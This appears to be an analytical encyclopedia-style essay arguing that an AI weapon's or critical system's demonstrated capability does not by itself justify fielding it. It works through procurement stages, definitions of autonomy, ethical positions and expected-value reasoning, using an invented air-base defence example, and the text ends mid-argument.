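# The principle that capability does not justify deployment of AI in weapons and critical systems

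## What the principle claims and what counts as fielding

The principle that capability does not justify deployment governs decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and in other systems on which lives depend. It holds that showing that a system can do something is not by itself a reason to put it into service. Anyone who wants to put it into service must give separate reasons, such as a real need and evidence from realistic trials. The more a failure could kill people or cut off something a society depends on, the stronger those reasons must be.

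Capability here means what a system has done in a test or demonstration. Fielding means giving a system to the people who will use it in real operations; for civil systems the usual word is deployment. The principle is that capability is necessary for fielding but does not justify it, so fielding needs its own argument. The principle allows research, including laboratory work to find out exactly what a weapon could do, if only to defend against it. It also does not condemn military AI as a whole, which includes machine learning that predicts when an engine will need repair. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that objections to one type of system often fail against another. In their view, the system alone rarely settles whether anyone may use it, and the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

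### Five decisions that people run together

An argument about "building killer robots" can concern any of five decisions, which different people make at different times.

| Decision | What a yes authorises | What remains if the next answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finding out whether something is possible | Knowledge |
| Development | Building a working system for a stated task | A prototype that nobody orders |
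| Purchase | Paying for units and their upkeep | Equipment in a store or on a test range |
| Fielding | Handing the system to ordinary users for real operations | A trained unit with the system switched off |
| Use in a given operation | Switching it on here, now, against these targets | (no further decision) |

A yes in one row does not imply a yes in the row below it. Wood and colleagues report that the German firm Helsing had its Centaur software fly a Saab Gripen E fighter, with a human supervising on board, in mock combat against a second, piloted Gripen. The flight showed a capability but left open whether an air force should buy the software, hand it to squadrons or use it against an enemy. A government could have stopped at any of those points.

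Even a policy meant to speed up fielding distinguishes it from purchase. On 28 September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons to operators faster. The department issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Under one of the memorandum's rules, buying, testing or delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires trained people and permissions as well as hardware, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum also distinguishes fielding from use. It leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, according to the department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS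 Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A commander may therefore receive an approved interceptor and still lack authority to fire it on a particular day.

Use can be divided further into separate decisions, each of which can be refused. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between beginning a military operation, choosing targets within it, and firing a particular weapon at a particular target.

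States disagree about which of these decisions outside rules should cover. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group agreed a final report in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the final version dropped its references to design and development after Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes. Turkey went further and said, according to a United Nations transcript of the session, that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity. The principle is compatible with Turkey's position and applies most strongly to the last three rows of the table.

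Some borderline cases count as fielding whatever they are called. The American memorandum allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, so that operators can use a system while others finish the paperwork. That is limited fielding, because the system is in real use. A "trial" at a base that relies on the equipment for protection is also fielding. A software update that enables a new firing mode in a gun the unit already owns is a new fielding decision, even though nobody has bought or delivered anything.

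### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and critical systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy is a long-standing example. Its operators decide where and when to launch it, and the weapon then finds and strikes an enemy radar by itself.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, and a person makes the decision. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, a database the Israel Defense Forces have used, which gives people risk scores based on signs such as their phone contacts and changes of address, then ranks them as possible targets. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the details are less certain than if they came from a published specification. Such software doesn't fire anything, and Horowitz and Kahn insist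 that it is not a weapon system. People can still die when it fails, because the person who receives a ranked list may accept it too readily.

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cut off something a society depends on, such as power, health care or public payments. For example, the control systems that balance supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid are critical. This term is about the consequences of failure, whereas the other two are about how work is divided between person and machine, so two terms can apply to one system. Harpy is both an autonomous weapon and a critical system, while a program that schedules leave for the unit operating it is neither.

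### Why "autonomous" is a disputed category

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows American usage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bans no type of weapon and only sets out when a system needs extra review, as Lawfare explains. It originally defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Gubrud (2015) welcomed that wording because it set aside arguments about free will and moral autonomy. But he objected to the separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which were exempt from the extra review even if they were meant to kill people.

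Britain once defined autonomy much more narrowly. In 2011 its Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, comes close to requiring general intelligence and self-awareness. Hardly any weapon in service would count as autonomous under that definition, whereas weapons several decades old count under the American one.

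A single verb can determine which weapons a definition covers. The political scientist Heather Roff, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes, asked whether "select" in the American definition means anything more than "detect". In the UN talks, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists "identify" among the most debated issues of one week. An early draft covered weapons that can select and engage a target, while the December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, covered those that can "identify, select, and engage" one. Each added verb is a further condition, so the longer list covers fewer weapons. If a soldier identifies the target and the missile then selects and engages it, the later definition may not cover the missile.

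Better wording may not be enough to fix the definitions, because one weapon can change category while it is in use. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that takes over the final approach when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, making a remotely piloted drone autonomous for its last seconds. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes the same point about an American gun system that defends against rockets and mortar shells and can meet more than one of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on its mode. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that people who use the same term may mean anything from a cruise missile that flies without satellite navigation to a machine that chooses whom to kill.

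Official statements are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" (Bloomberg, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Yet since the 1980s the Pentagon has fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which can both detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. These facts need not conflict, because the automation in older weapons may rely on techniques that few people now call AI. But someone who heard only the official's statement could wrongly conclude that the United States has no such weapons in service.

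The UN expert group settled on a provisional answer in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, the chair told delegates that the characterization depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that its purpose and primary function are irrelevant. He said a weapon that is given a whole class of targets and picks which objects in it to attack still falls within the characterization. He distinguished this from giving the weapon a particular formation that the attackers have identified. In November the treaty's members gave themselves two years to work out an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

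The person who signs off on fielding a system can set aside the dispute over its label and ask which tasks it performs without a human, against what kinds of object, in what area and for how long. In the UN text, capability determines only whether the rules for such weapons apply, not whether a state should field one.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1954 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, testified at the hearing on his security clearance. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was speaking of the hydrogen bomb, but he said the atomic bomb had gone the same way. He could think of nobody who had opposed making it, and the debates afterwards were about what to do with it. One participant's recollection,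 given at a hearing about his own conduct, is poor evidence for a general law, but it clearly describes a project in which people argued only about the last decision.

In the late 1960s, the planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan summed up the habit in an essay called *The Triumph of Technology*, subtitled "'Can' Implies 'Ought'". The subtitle reverses a maxim of moral philosophy, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The reversed form means that whatever becomes possible ought to be done. As a remedy, Ozbekhan proposed that planners first establish norms and then assess what is feasible in light of them. He expected this to free policy from expediency.

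In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described a different mechanism. He used the term "technological imperative" for what a technology requires of its surroundings once someone has chosen it. A person who wants a result and has picked a means to it must also supply everything the means requires. Cars need roads, fuel and repair shops, and a society that runs on electricity will feel obliged to build as many power stations as it takes. Because the pressure starts after a choice, Winner's imperative is weaker than the rule Ozbekhan attacked, but it explains, as that rule does not, why each refusal in the table is harder than the one before it. Once a ministry has bought a weapon, trained crews and built sheds for it, refusing to field it looks like waste. Winner did not think this made refusal impossible. He called the larger pattern a "voluntary determinism"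 and compared owning a technology to having a child, a commitment that brings others with it.

### A hypothetical case: air defence at a military base

Suppose a manufacturer offers a military base an air-defence system made up of a radar, cameras, classification software and a gun. In approval mode, the software marks a suspected hostile drone and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires without the operator's approval. The figures that follow are invented.

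The radar detects a small drone at 2 kilometres. Flying at 40 metres a second, the drone reaches the fence 50 seconds later. An operator needs 15 seconds to examine one track and approve a shot. Even if the shots themselves take no time, the operator can handle three drones that arrive together (45 seconds) but not four (60 seconds). This is a serious argument for automatic mode.

Hostile drones come about once a month, occasionally in a group. Harmless objects enter the gun's range about 20 times a day: birds, hobby drones, the base's own drones, and a helicopter that serves a nearby hospital. A false alarm occurs when the software reports one of these as a threat, and in automatic mode the gun then fires at it. At the manufacturer's demonstration, the system in automatic mode hit 19 of 20 target drones and fired at none of the 50 harmless objects that flew past.

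The commander can decline the system, accept it with automatic mode locked, or accept it with both modes open, perhaps only at certain hours or in certain directions. On the UN chair's reading, a system that picks its own targets from the class "drones" is an autonomous weapon even if the crew always keeps it in approval mode. His remarks leave open whether a software lock removes the capability.

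### Regretted deployments and bad decisions

A regretted deployment is one that its owner or an official inquiry later withdrew, compensated for, or found should not have gone ahead as it did. The definition relies on recorded acts so that anyone can check whether a case meets it. Meeting it does not show that the original decision was bad, because owners withdraw sound systems when budgets shrink, and the best available choice sometimes ends in deaths.

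To judge the decision, one has to ask what the people responsible knew at the time and what they could have learned from a trial they had the time and money to run. One then has to ask whether a careful person, given that evidence and the alternatives then available, could have accepted the risk for the expected gain. After that, one should consider the outcome as a clue to what they may have overlooked. Winner usefully distinguishes between some effects of a new technology that nobody could have foreseen and many so-called unintended effects that people could have foreseen and controlled, but that the plan did nothing to prevent.

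Two commanders at the imaginary base show the difference. One turns on automatic mode based on the demonstration alone, and nothing goes wrong for a year. The other runs trials with the base's own crews, prevents the gun from firing into the hospital's flight path, and turns on automatic mode only during attacks by several drones at once. During one such attack, the gun shoots down a light aircraft that has strayed off course. Only the second deployment will lead to an inquiry and compensation and be recorded as regretted, although the first was the worse decision.

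Collections of regretted deployments are biased because inquiries usually follow harm, and reckless decisions that turned out well leave few records. Counting such cases therefore cannot show how often fielding decisions go wrong. Single cases can still show which warnings were available beforehand and how the owners responded to new evidence. That response matters because keeping a system in service after a first false alarm is also a decision, made with more knowledge than the decision to field it.

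## Why ability is not a reason to deploy, and when waiting is the wrong choice

In the manufacturer's demonstration at the imaginary air base, the gun shot down drones without an operator. It doesn't follow that the commander should let it do so, because a result on a test range doesn't by itself establish what anyone should do. People who draw that conclusion are adding premises of their own, usually without noticing, and at least five of those premises have to be true for the argument to work.

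| Premise | What it claims at the base | What the demonstration showed about it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Raids come that a crew in approval mode cannot stop, and no simpler remedy would do | Nothing |
| Adequate reliability | In this traffic and weather, the gun hits hostile drones and almost never fires at anything else | A little: 50 harmless objects amount to two and a half days' traffic |
| Lawfulness | The commander can use automatic mode within the law | Nothing |
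| Effective supervision | The base's own crew can prevent or stop a mistake | Nothing |
| A way back | The base can switch automatic mode off and repair the harm done before then | Nothing |

Whether automatic mode is needed depends on the alternatives. It helps only against raids too large for one operator, who can handle three drones. A second operator with a second screen would raise the limit to six. If the largest raid on record was five drones, hiring that operator might be enough, and a person would still look at every track.

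Automatic mode is also worth having exactly when nobody has time to check each shot and veto the bad ones, because otherwise the base could stay in approval mode. Human supervision of automatic mode therefore cannot mean checking every shot. The commander can still supervise by deciding beforehand in which directions the gun may fire and by setting a stop condition, a result that suspends automatic mode, such as a single shot at a harmless object.

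Strength in one premise can sometimes make up for weakness in another, though no amount of reliability makes up for unlawfulness. For example, a system that the crew can shut down quickly, and whose errors waste only ammunition, may reasonably go into service with less evidence that it is reliable.

Even so, the short argument is partly right. Before the gun existed, nobody could have blamed the commander when a fourth drone got through, but now somebody can. Once a capability exists, not using it is a choice. A commander who refuses to use it should be able to explain why, which is a much smaller obligation than having to use it.

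### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof normally falls on whoever proposes to field the system. The proposer or the supplier holds the test data. The people a mistake would harm, here a helicopter crew and their patient, usually do not know that anyone is making the decision. The burden is heavier when the harm is irreversible, by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Let *p* be the probability that the system is sound, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it is flawed, both measured against carrying on as before. On average, fielding the system is better than not fielding it only if *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must exceed *L*/(*L* + *G*). If the gain is 20 and the loss is 150, in whatever units the commander uses to compare wrecked equipment, injuries and deaths, the commander needs to be more than 88% confident that the system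 is sound. If a flaw would be noticed early and the base could undo most of the damage, so that *L* is only 30, the required confidence drops to 60%. The first case requires more confidence only because a flaw there does more harm, not because the technology is new.

The same formula can also favor deployment over waiting. Deaths in a raid that the gun would have stopped count as much as deaths in a helicopter that it shot down. If raids are deadly enough to raise *G* to 150, the required confidence is 50%. A commander who has good trial results and still refuses to deploy the gun then has to justify that decision. The burden of producing evidence starts with whoever proposes deployment, but strong evidence and a deadly status quo can shift it to whoever refuses.

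Some people will object that the two kinds of death are not equivalent, because in one case the base kills and in the other it fails to prevent a killing. Anyone who thinks killing is worse can enter a larger *L*, which raises the required confidence again. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows how much confidence each position requires.

### Moral grounds for restraint

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this kind of even-handed weighing was unsuited to powerful technology. He argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that the effects of modern technology reach much further than people can foresee. When a hopeful and a fearful forecast are both credible, he wanted to give the fearful one more weight. Like Winner, he thought people have more freedom when they take the first step with a technology than they do later. His strictest rule forbids risking humanity's existence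 for any gain.

That rule is relevant to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but a gun on one airfield falls far outside it. For systems like the gun, Jonas supports leaning towards caution but doesn't say how far. Leaning towards caution also gives little guidance when the feared outcome is what will happen without the system.

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, derive more practical duties from the just war tradition, the body of thought about when war is permissible and how people may fight it. They argue that *jus ante bellum*, or justice in preparing for war, allows a state to invest in AI weapons to protect its population, but requires it to prepare in ways that limit the risk of going to war unjustly or fighting unjustly.

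In their view, AI weapons raise both risks because they tend to be brittle and opaque. A brittle system works only in the circumstances its makers planned for, and its operators may not notice when those circumstances change. An opaque system makes recommendations without giving reasons its operators can understand. In a crisis, a rival may also be unable to tell whether a human intended what the machine did, and may assume the worst.

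They draw two duties from this. Before deploying such a weapon, a state must test it rigorously and review whether it can comply with international law. The state must also develop it in ways that do not frighten other states into skipping their own tests, which means it should avoid boasting of a decisive advantage, commit publicly to review before deployment, and share how it tests without revealing the design.

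Regan and Davidovic accept some risk of failure even after testing, because a complex system may meet more situations than anyone could test. They ask for weapons that fail without causing harm. They also recommend gradual deployment, quoting a review of test methods that compares it to how hospitals give medical residents more freedom step by step. They want testers to ask whether a person, or something other than AI, would do part of the job better. Testers must redo some tests when the system moves to a new environment.

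They also want commanders to have more than confidence that a weapon is predictable. They borrow a distinction from Roff and Danks, saying that people trust a colleague in an unforeseen situation because they know the colleague's values, and that such trust is much harder to establish in a machine. The commander at the base can learn little from a record of past hits about how the gun will respond to an object that nobody thought to include in the trial.

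In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) issued in May, Leo XIV (2026) rejects the just war tradition that Regan and Davidovic build on. He calls the theory "now outdated", although he preserves a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". He writes that autonomous weapons make war more feasible and less subject to human control, which conflicts with the principle that armed force is a last resort.

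He then prohibits anyone from entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He argues that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another human being as a person, none of which is a calculation. He also gives criteria for cases short of the prohibition. The people who design, train, authorise and use a system must be identifiable and answerable. Speed must not be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision. Those who use force must not confuse civilians with combatants. Any system used in war must leave a record that lets others reconstruct how a decision was made.

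The gun at the base is an awkward case for this prohibition because nearly all its intended targets are uncrewed drones, and destroying one kills nobody. The decision to fire becomes lethal when the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone. The encyclical leaves room for two readings. A strict one would rule out automatic mode wherever a crewed aircraft might come into range, while a more lenient one might allow it in a sector closed to other traffic.

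Regan and Davidovic agree with Pope Leo XIV that capability alone does not justify deploying a weapon, but they think a good enough process of testing and review can. For the Pope, even a perfect test record would not answer the objection to letting AI make lethal decisions. Someone who shares his view will therefore weigh testing and delay only for systems that leave the lethal decision to a person.

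### The duty to deploy what saves lives

Restraint can also do harm, and some writers think the harm is great enough to make deployment a duty. In *Moral predators*, Strawser (2010) argued for a duty to use uninhabited aircraft. He relied on a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to a lethal danger the goal does not require. By this principle, if a drone can do the job as well as a crewed plane, sending the crewed plane wrongs the pilot. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his remark that drones continue a long history of moving warriors further from their enemies to protect them.

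The principle applies only to good goals. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) observes that the obligation to remove soldiers from danger is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust goal. The principle also assumes that the safer means works as well, so it again depends on the premise of reliability.

Its focus on the soldier leaves open who else bears the risk. An air force that protects its pilots by accepting more mistakes on the ground shifts risk from people who enlisted to people who did not. Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, but still treat this as the crucial question. They argue that a weapon must redistribute risk fairly, and expect that some autonomous weapons will. At the base, automatic mode makes the garrison safer but puts the helicopter and its patients at new risk. A commander who cared about fairness would have to consider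 who bears the risk as well as whether total deaths fall.

A duty to use autonomous weapons also depends on machines choosing targets at least as well as people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that they could. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it does not want revenge for a dead comrade.

Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, makes a similar case from experience of command. He is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once led the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi military had placed air-defence weapons near sites protected by the laws of war, and he had them destroyed with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. He argues that greater accuracy lets forces use small charges or none at all, and that autonomy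 will increase accuracy. Software does not misjudge a target from hunger or lack of sleep, and uncrewed aircraft can circle longer before anyone has to decide. He also expects faster strikes to shorten wars and large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft to deter them.

The inert bombs are a good example of precision saving lives, but a human commander approved that method of attack, so the story supports the case for guided weapons better than the case for autonomous ones. Many of the essay's other claims are hypotheses, such as that properly designed software "could" recommend lawful targets and that autonomous weapons "have the potential" to reduce harm. These give a government a reason to run trials. Deptula's argument that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, because by definition they select their targets, fails because the gun at the base would also be selecting a target if it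 picked out the hospital's helicopter.

His strongest point questions the morality of a policy that avoids possible accidental deaths but allows atrocities an enemy is certain to commit. If refusing to deploy a system would lead to a massacre, worry about accidents is a poor excuse for refusing. But the argument depends on that certainty, and a decision maker seldom knows that one system will make the difference.

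O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, replies to the claim that machines will follow the law better than soldiers. She argues that rules about conduct in battle are only part of the law. If the resort to force was illegal, it does not matter that the weapon spared civilians, and a weapon that acts alone might start an illegal conflict. She adds that nobody can predict what a learning system will choose and that a machine can imitate conscience but never have one.

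Her point about prediction applies to the weapons she describes, whose learning software can override the limits its programmers gave it. It applies less well to a gun whose software changes only in updates and whose mounting physically cannot turn towards the flight path. Her point about conscience applies no matter how well the software behaves. It is as strong as the Pope's prohibition and, like that prohibition, is harder to apply to a weapon aimed at objects.

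Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, object to autonomous weapons even if, as defenders assume, machines come to obey the law of armed conflict perfectly. That law prohibits some attacks and permits others, but generally requires none. Soldiers sometimes spare a lawful target out of compassion, for political reasons, or for no reason at all, so war can do less harm than the law allows. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target it found would remove that restraint, and could kill more people than soldiers would have without breaking the law.

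Shany and Shereshevsky add two caveats. Designers might build restraint into the machine, although a machine that copied human behaviour could also copy fear and hatred. And if autonomous weapons reduced suffering enough, the benefit could outweigh the loss of human choice. They therefore demand a stronger case for deployment rather than an absolute ban. They generally exempt decision-support systems, because a person who receives a recommendation can still decline it.

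This argument matters most for weapons aimed at people. It matters little for systems that shoot down incoming drones, because a human operator would not spare a drone out of compassion. A duty to deploy is easiest to establish for purely defensive systems of this kind, provided they are actually reliable. A commander can also fail in that duty by never running the trial that would show whether the system works.

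### What a trial is worth

Running the trial has drawbacks, and economists have a method for weighing them. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies decisions to develop wild land when the development can't be undone and the land's value is uncertain. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the model in two periods. Developing the land in the first period settles the matter for both, while an owner who preserves it can still choose either way in the second, when they will know more.

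The later payoff is *a* if the owner preserves and *b* if the owner develops. An owner who fixes the plan today can only compare averages, so expects the larger of E[*a*] and E[*b*]. An owner who waits chooses after learning the payoffs, so expects E[max(*a*, *b*)], which is never smaller. The difference is the quasi-option value, which comes from being able to act on new information. It does not depend on any dislike of risk.

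Fielding automatic mode is like developing the land, because nobody can undo the harm from a bad shot. Suppose the commander thinks the system is sound with probability 0.9, the gain is still 20 and the loss is still 150. A trial delays the system, which loses protection worth 4 if the system is sound and nothing if it is flawed, because a flawed system would have given no protection worth having. The trial never rejects a sound system.

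| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never field | | 0 |
| Field now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 3 |
| Run a trial that always finds the flaw, field if it passes | 0.9 × (20 − 4) | 14.4 |
| Run a trial that finds the flaw half the time, field if it passes | 0.9 × 16 − 0.05 × 150 | 6.9 |
| Run a trial that never finds the flaw, then field anyway | 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 150 | −0.6 |

Running even a mediocre trial before fielding is worth more than twice as much as fielding now, because it removes half of a very large loss. A trial that cannot find the flaw only wastes time. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. People may learn more about land just by waiting, but they learn more about a gun only by testing it, so a commander who postpones the decision without arranging a trial loses time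 and learns nothing.

By the same calculation, waiting is the wrong choice when the expected loss from delay exceeds the expected saving from a trial. The expected saving is 15 (0.1 × 150) times the probability that the trial catches the flaw, and the expected loss is 0.9 times the protection lost during the delay. If that lost protection is more than about 16.7, fielding now is better than even a trial that always finds the flaw. For a trial that finds it half the time, the limit is about 8.3.

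Three of the inputs need to be justified before anyone relies on the result. If the trial also rejected one sound system in four, the 14.4 would fall to 10.8. The starting confidence matters even more. A commander who is more than about 97% sure that the system is sound should skip even a perfect trial, because the expected harm from the delay is then greater than the expected harm the trial would prevent. If a salesman's demonstration raises a commander's confidence from 90% to 98%, it therefore removes the case for the trial, so it is worth checking what evidence supports that increase.

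A smaller loss can also make fielding now the better choice. If the base could stop a flawed system early and repair most of the damage, reducing the loss to 30, fielding now would be worth 15, slightly more than the 14.4 from waiting. The ability to stop the system and repair the damage can therefore partly replace a trial. The commander could turn on automatic mode in one direction, over empty ground, to gather evidence while the rest of the perimeter stays in approval mode.

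Disagreement about these inputs may matter more than the refinement itself. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting to learn mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. For the base, that would mean putting more effort into estimating the chance of a flaw and the harm it could do than into the formula.

### Waiting in wartime

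Delay does more harm in wartime. Suppose that automatic mode is worth 2 units a month at the peacetime rate of raids, so the loss of 4 units from delay corresponds to a two-month trial. The limit of 16.7 then allows a perfect trial of just over eight months. If raids become five times as frequent, each month of delay loses 10 units, and the longest worthwhile trial shrinks to about seven weeks. The two-month trial, sensible in peacetime, now does more harm than good. A one-month trial would still be worth running if it caught the flaw more than six times in ten.

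So a war is usually a reason to shorten trials and concentrate them on the worst failures. Skipping them makes sense when even a short trial would do more harm than it could prevent, or when no available trial could find the flaw that people fear. Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming is also irreversible and continues while governments wait for better science.

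War can also increase the loss from a flaw, because more friendly aircraft fly near the base and some return damaged and unable to identify themselves. If that loss doubled to 300, the limit on the loss from delay would double to about 33, and a perfect trial of just over three months would be worthwhile at the wartime rate of raids. Being at war therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the trial should be long or short.

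The delay may also do less harm than it first appears, because the crew can still defend the base in approval mode. If nine raids in ten are small enough for the crew to handle that way, delaying automatic mode leaves the base more exposed only in the tenth. A commander who says there is no time to test should be able to say what happens to the base during the test, and how often.

### When several actors can each decide alone

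Several governments or companies often have the same capability, and any one of them can deploy it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that deployment then becomes too likely, even if all of them mean well.

Suppose a deployment would do harm, and each of five independent actors has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one deploys is 41%. With ten actors it is 65%, and with *N* actors who each err with probability *p*, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

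They propose a principle of conformity, which asks actors in this position to become less willing to act alone. Sharing evidence helps where secrecy allows it. An actor who cannot consult the others can still consider that, if it is the only one in favour, its estimate of the benefit is probably too high. In one version of their model, a single actor should proceed whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two actors, the estimate should exceed about half the typical error, and with four, it should exceed the full typical error. Actors can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines.

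A vote among the actors able to deploy a new capability can give too much weight to enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors may lack the capability because they judged it harmful and stopped developing it, and such a vote leaves them out.

The model only partly applies to weapons, because it assumes that everyone aims at the common good and that the value of a deployment does not depend on who carries it out. Neither assumption holds between enemies, and a government that expects a rival to field the system first faces a different problem. The model applies better to allied air forces, or to hospitals considering the same software, though their errors may not be independent. If all five had seen only the same misleading demonstration and drew the same conclusion from it, the chance that anyone deployed would fall from 41% to 10%, but in that 10% of cases all five would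 deploy.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses another objection, that much recognised progress came from people who acted against the judgment of their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues raise this point against themselves, giving the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the war in Vietnam when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that older societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse did some good by offsetting that pressure.

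Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem, because one mistaken actor could then block a system that saves lives. If five allies must all agree to a good air-defence system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they again have a 41% chance of blocking it. If the same five decided by majority vote, with a 10% chance of each being wrong, they would approve a bad system or block a good one less than 1% of the time.

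## Defence procurement from a stated need to permission to field

Within a single government, too, several people have to agree before a weapon reaches a unit. A defence ministry divides the decision, over several years, among officials who may never meet, and each can refuse. Countries name the steps differently and sometimes merge them, but the order below fits most large purchases.

| Decision | Who should decide | Document to demand | What a refusal looks like |
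|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Commanders who face the problem, and a staff that checks their claim | A description of the threat, its frequency and present losses, naming no product | Nobody opens a programme |
| Comparison of alternatives | Analysts who do not work for the programme | A costed comparison that includes buying nothing | A cheaper remedy, or none |
| Development | Senior research, policy and military officials | Requirements the system could fail, a test plan and a first legal review | Research continues without a contract to build |
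| Operational test | Testers independent of the programme | A report on failures as well as hits | A finding that the system is ineffective or unsuitable |
| Production | The official who controls the purchase money | The finished test report and the price of upkeep | A small batch for more tests, or no order |
| Permission to field | Policy, acquisition and military leaders together | A completed legal review, proof of training, a monitoring plan and stop conditions | Units stay in store, or go only to places where the evidence holds |

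For the imaginary air base, a useful statement of need would say how often past raids came, how large they were, and how many drones one operator can stop, without mentioning an automatic gun. Analysts could then compare the gun with a second operator, a jammer, nets over parked aircraft, or carrying on as before and accepting some damage. If they leave out that last option, they are bound to choose one of the others.

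The development documents should contain requirements that a system can fail, such as "shall not fire at the hospital helicopter on any of its normal routes", although even this leaves open how many flights the testers must watch. Any result would satisfy "shall minimise false alarms". In the operational test that follows, ordinary users operate the system under realistic conditions. American law generally bars the contractor's staff from such tests of major weapons, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

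### When a demonstration replaces the need

A supplier's demonstration can reverse the order, so that the product determines the stated need. Suppose officers watch a gun hit 19 drones out of 20 and ask for "an automatic gun that hits at least 90% of drones". Once that wording goes into the statement of need, the option of a second operator is no longer considered, because a person at a screen is not an automatic gun. The supplier's product meets the requirement because the requirement was based on it. This can happen without anyone lying, and every later document can still be in order.

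Government policy can encourage the same habit. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told security agencies to speed up adoption by identifying mission areas where AI could make operations more effective. Agencies following this instruction start with the technology and look for a use. The memorandum also requires testing and calls for systems that suit their intended use, so an agency can follow it without buying anything useless. But an official who must show progress in adoption has a reason to find needs that AI can meet.

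Demonstrations can still help identify a need. Soldiers may put up with a problem for years because they do not know that anyone can solve it, and seeing a machine work can show them what to ask for. The safeguard is to rewrite the need afterwards without the product's name or distinctive features, then check it against records from before the demonstration. At the base, this would mean checking the raid log to see whether four or more drones had ever arrived together.

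### Producing before testing is finished

Ministries often start production while tests are still running, because factories take time to start up and a threat may be growing. Some early production is unavoidable, since testers need units like those soldiers will receive. For major weapons, American law allows a limited first run but bars full production until initial operational testing is complete.

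Early production makes cancellation costly even for officials who rightly disregard money already spent. Suppose a ministry plans to buy 40 guns at $5 million each, $200 million in all, and tests show that the complete set is worth only $120 million to it. Suppose also that a partial set is worth nothing, because the ministry would not maintain training and spare parts for only a few guns.

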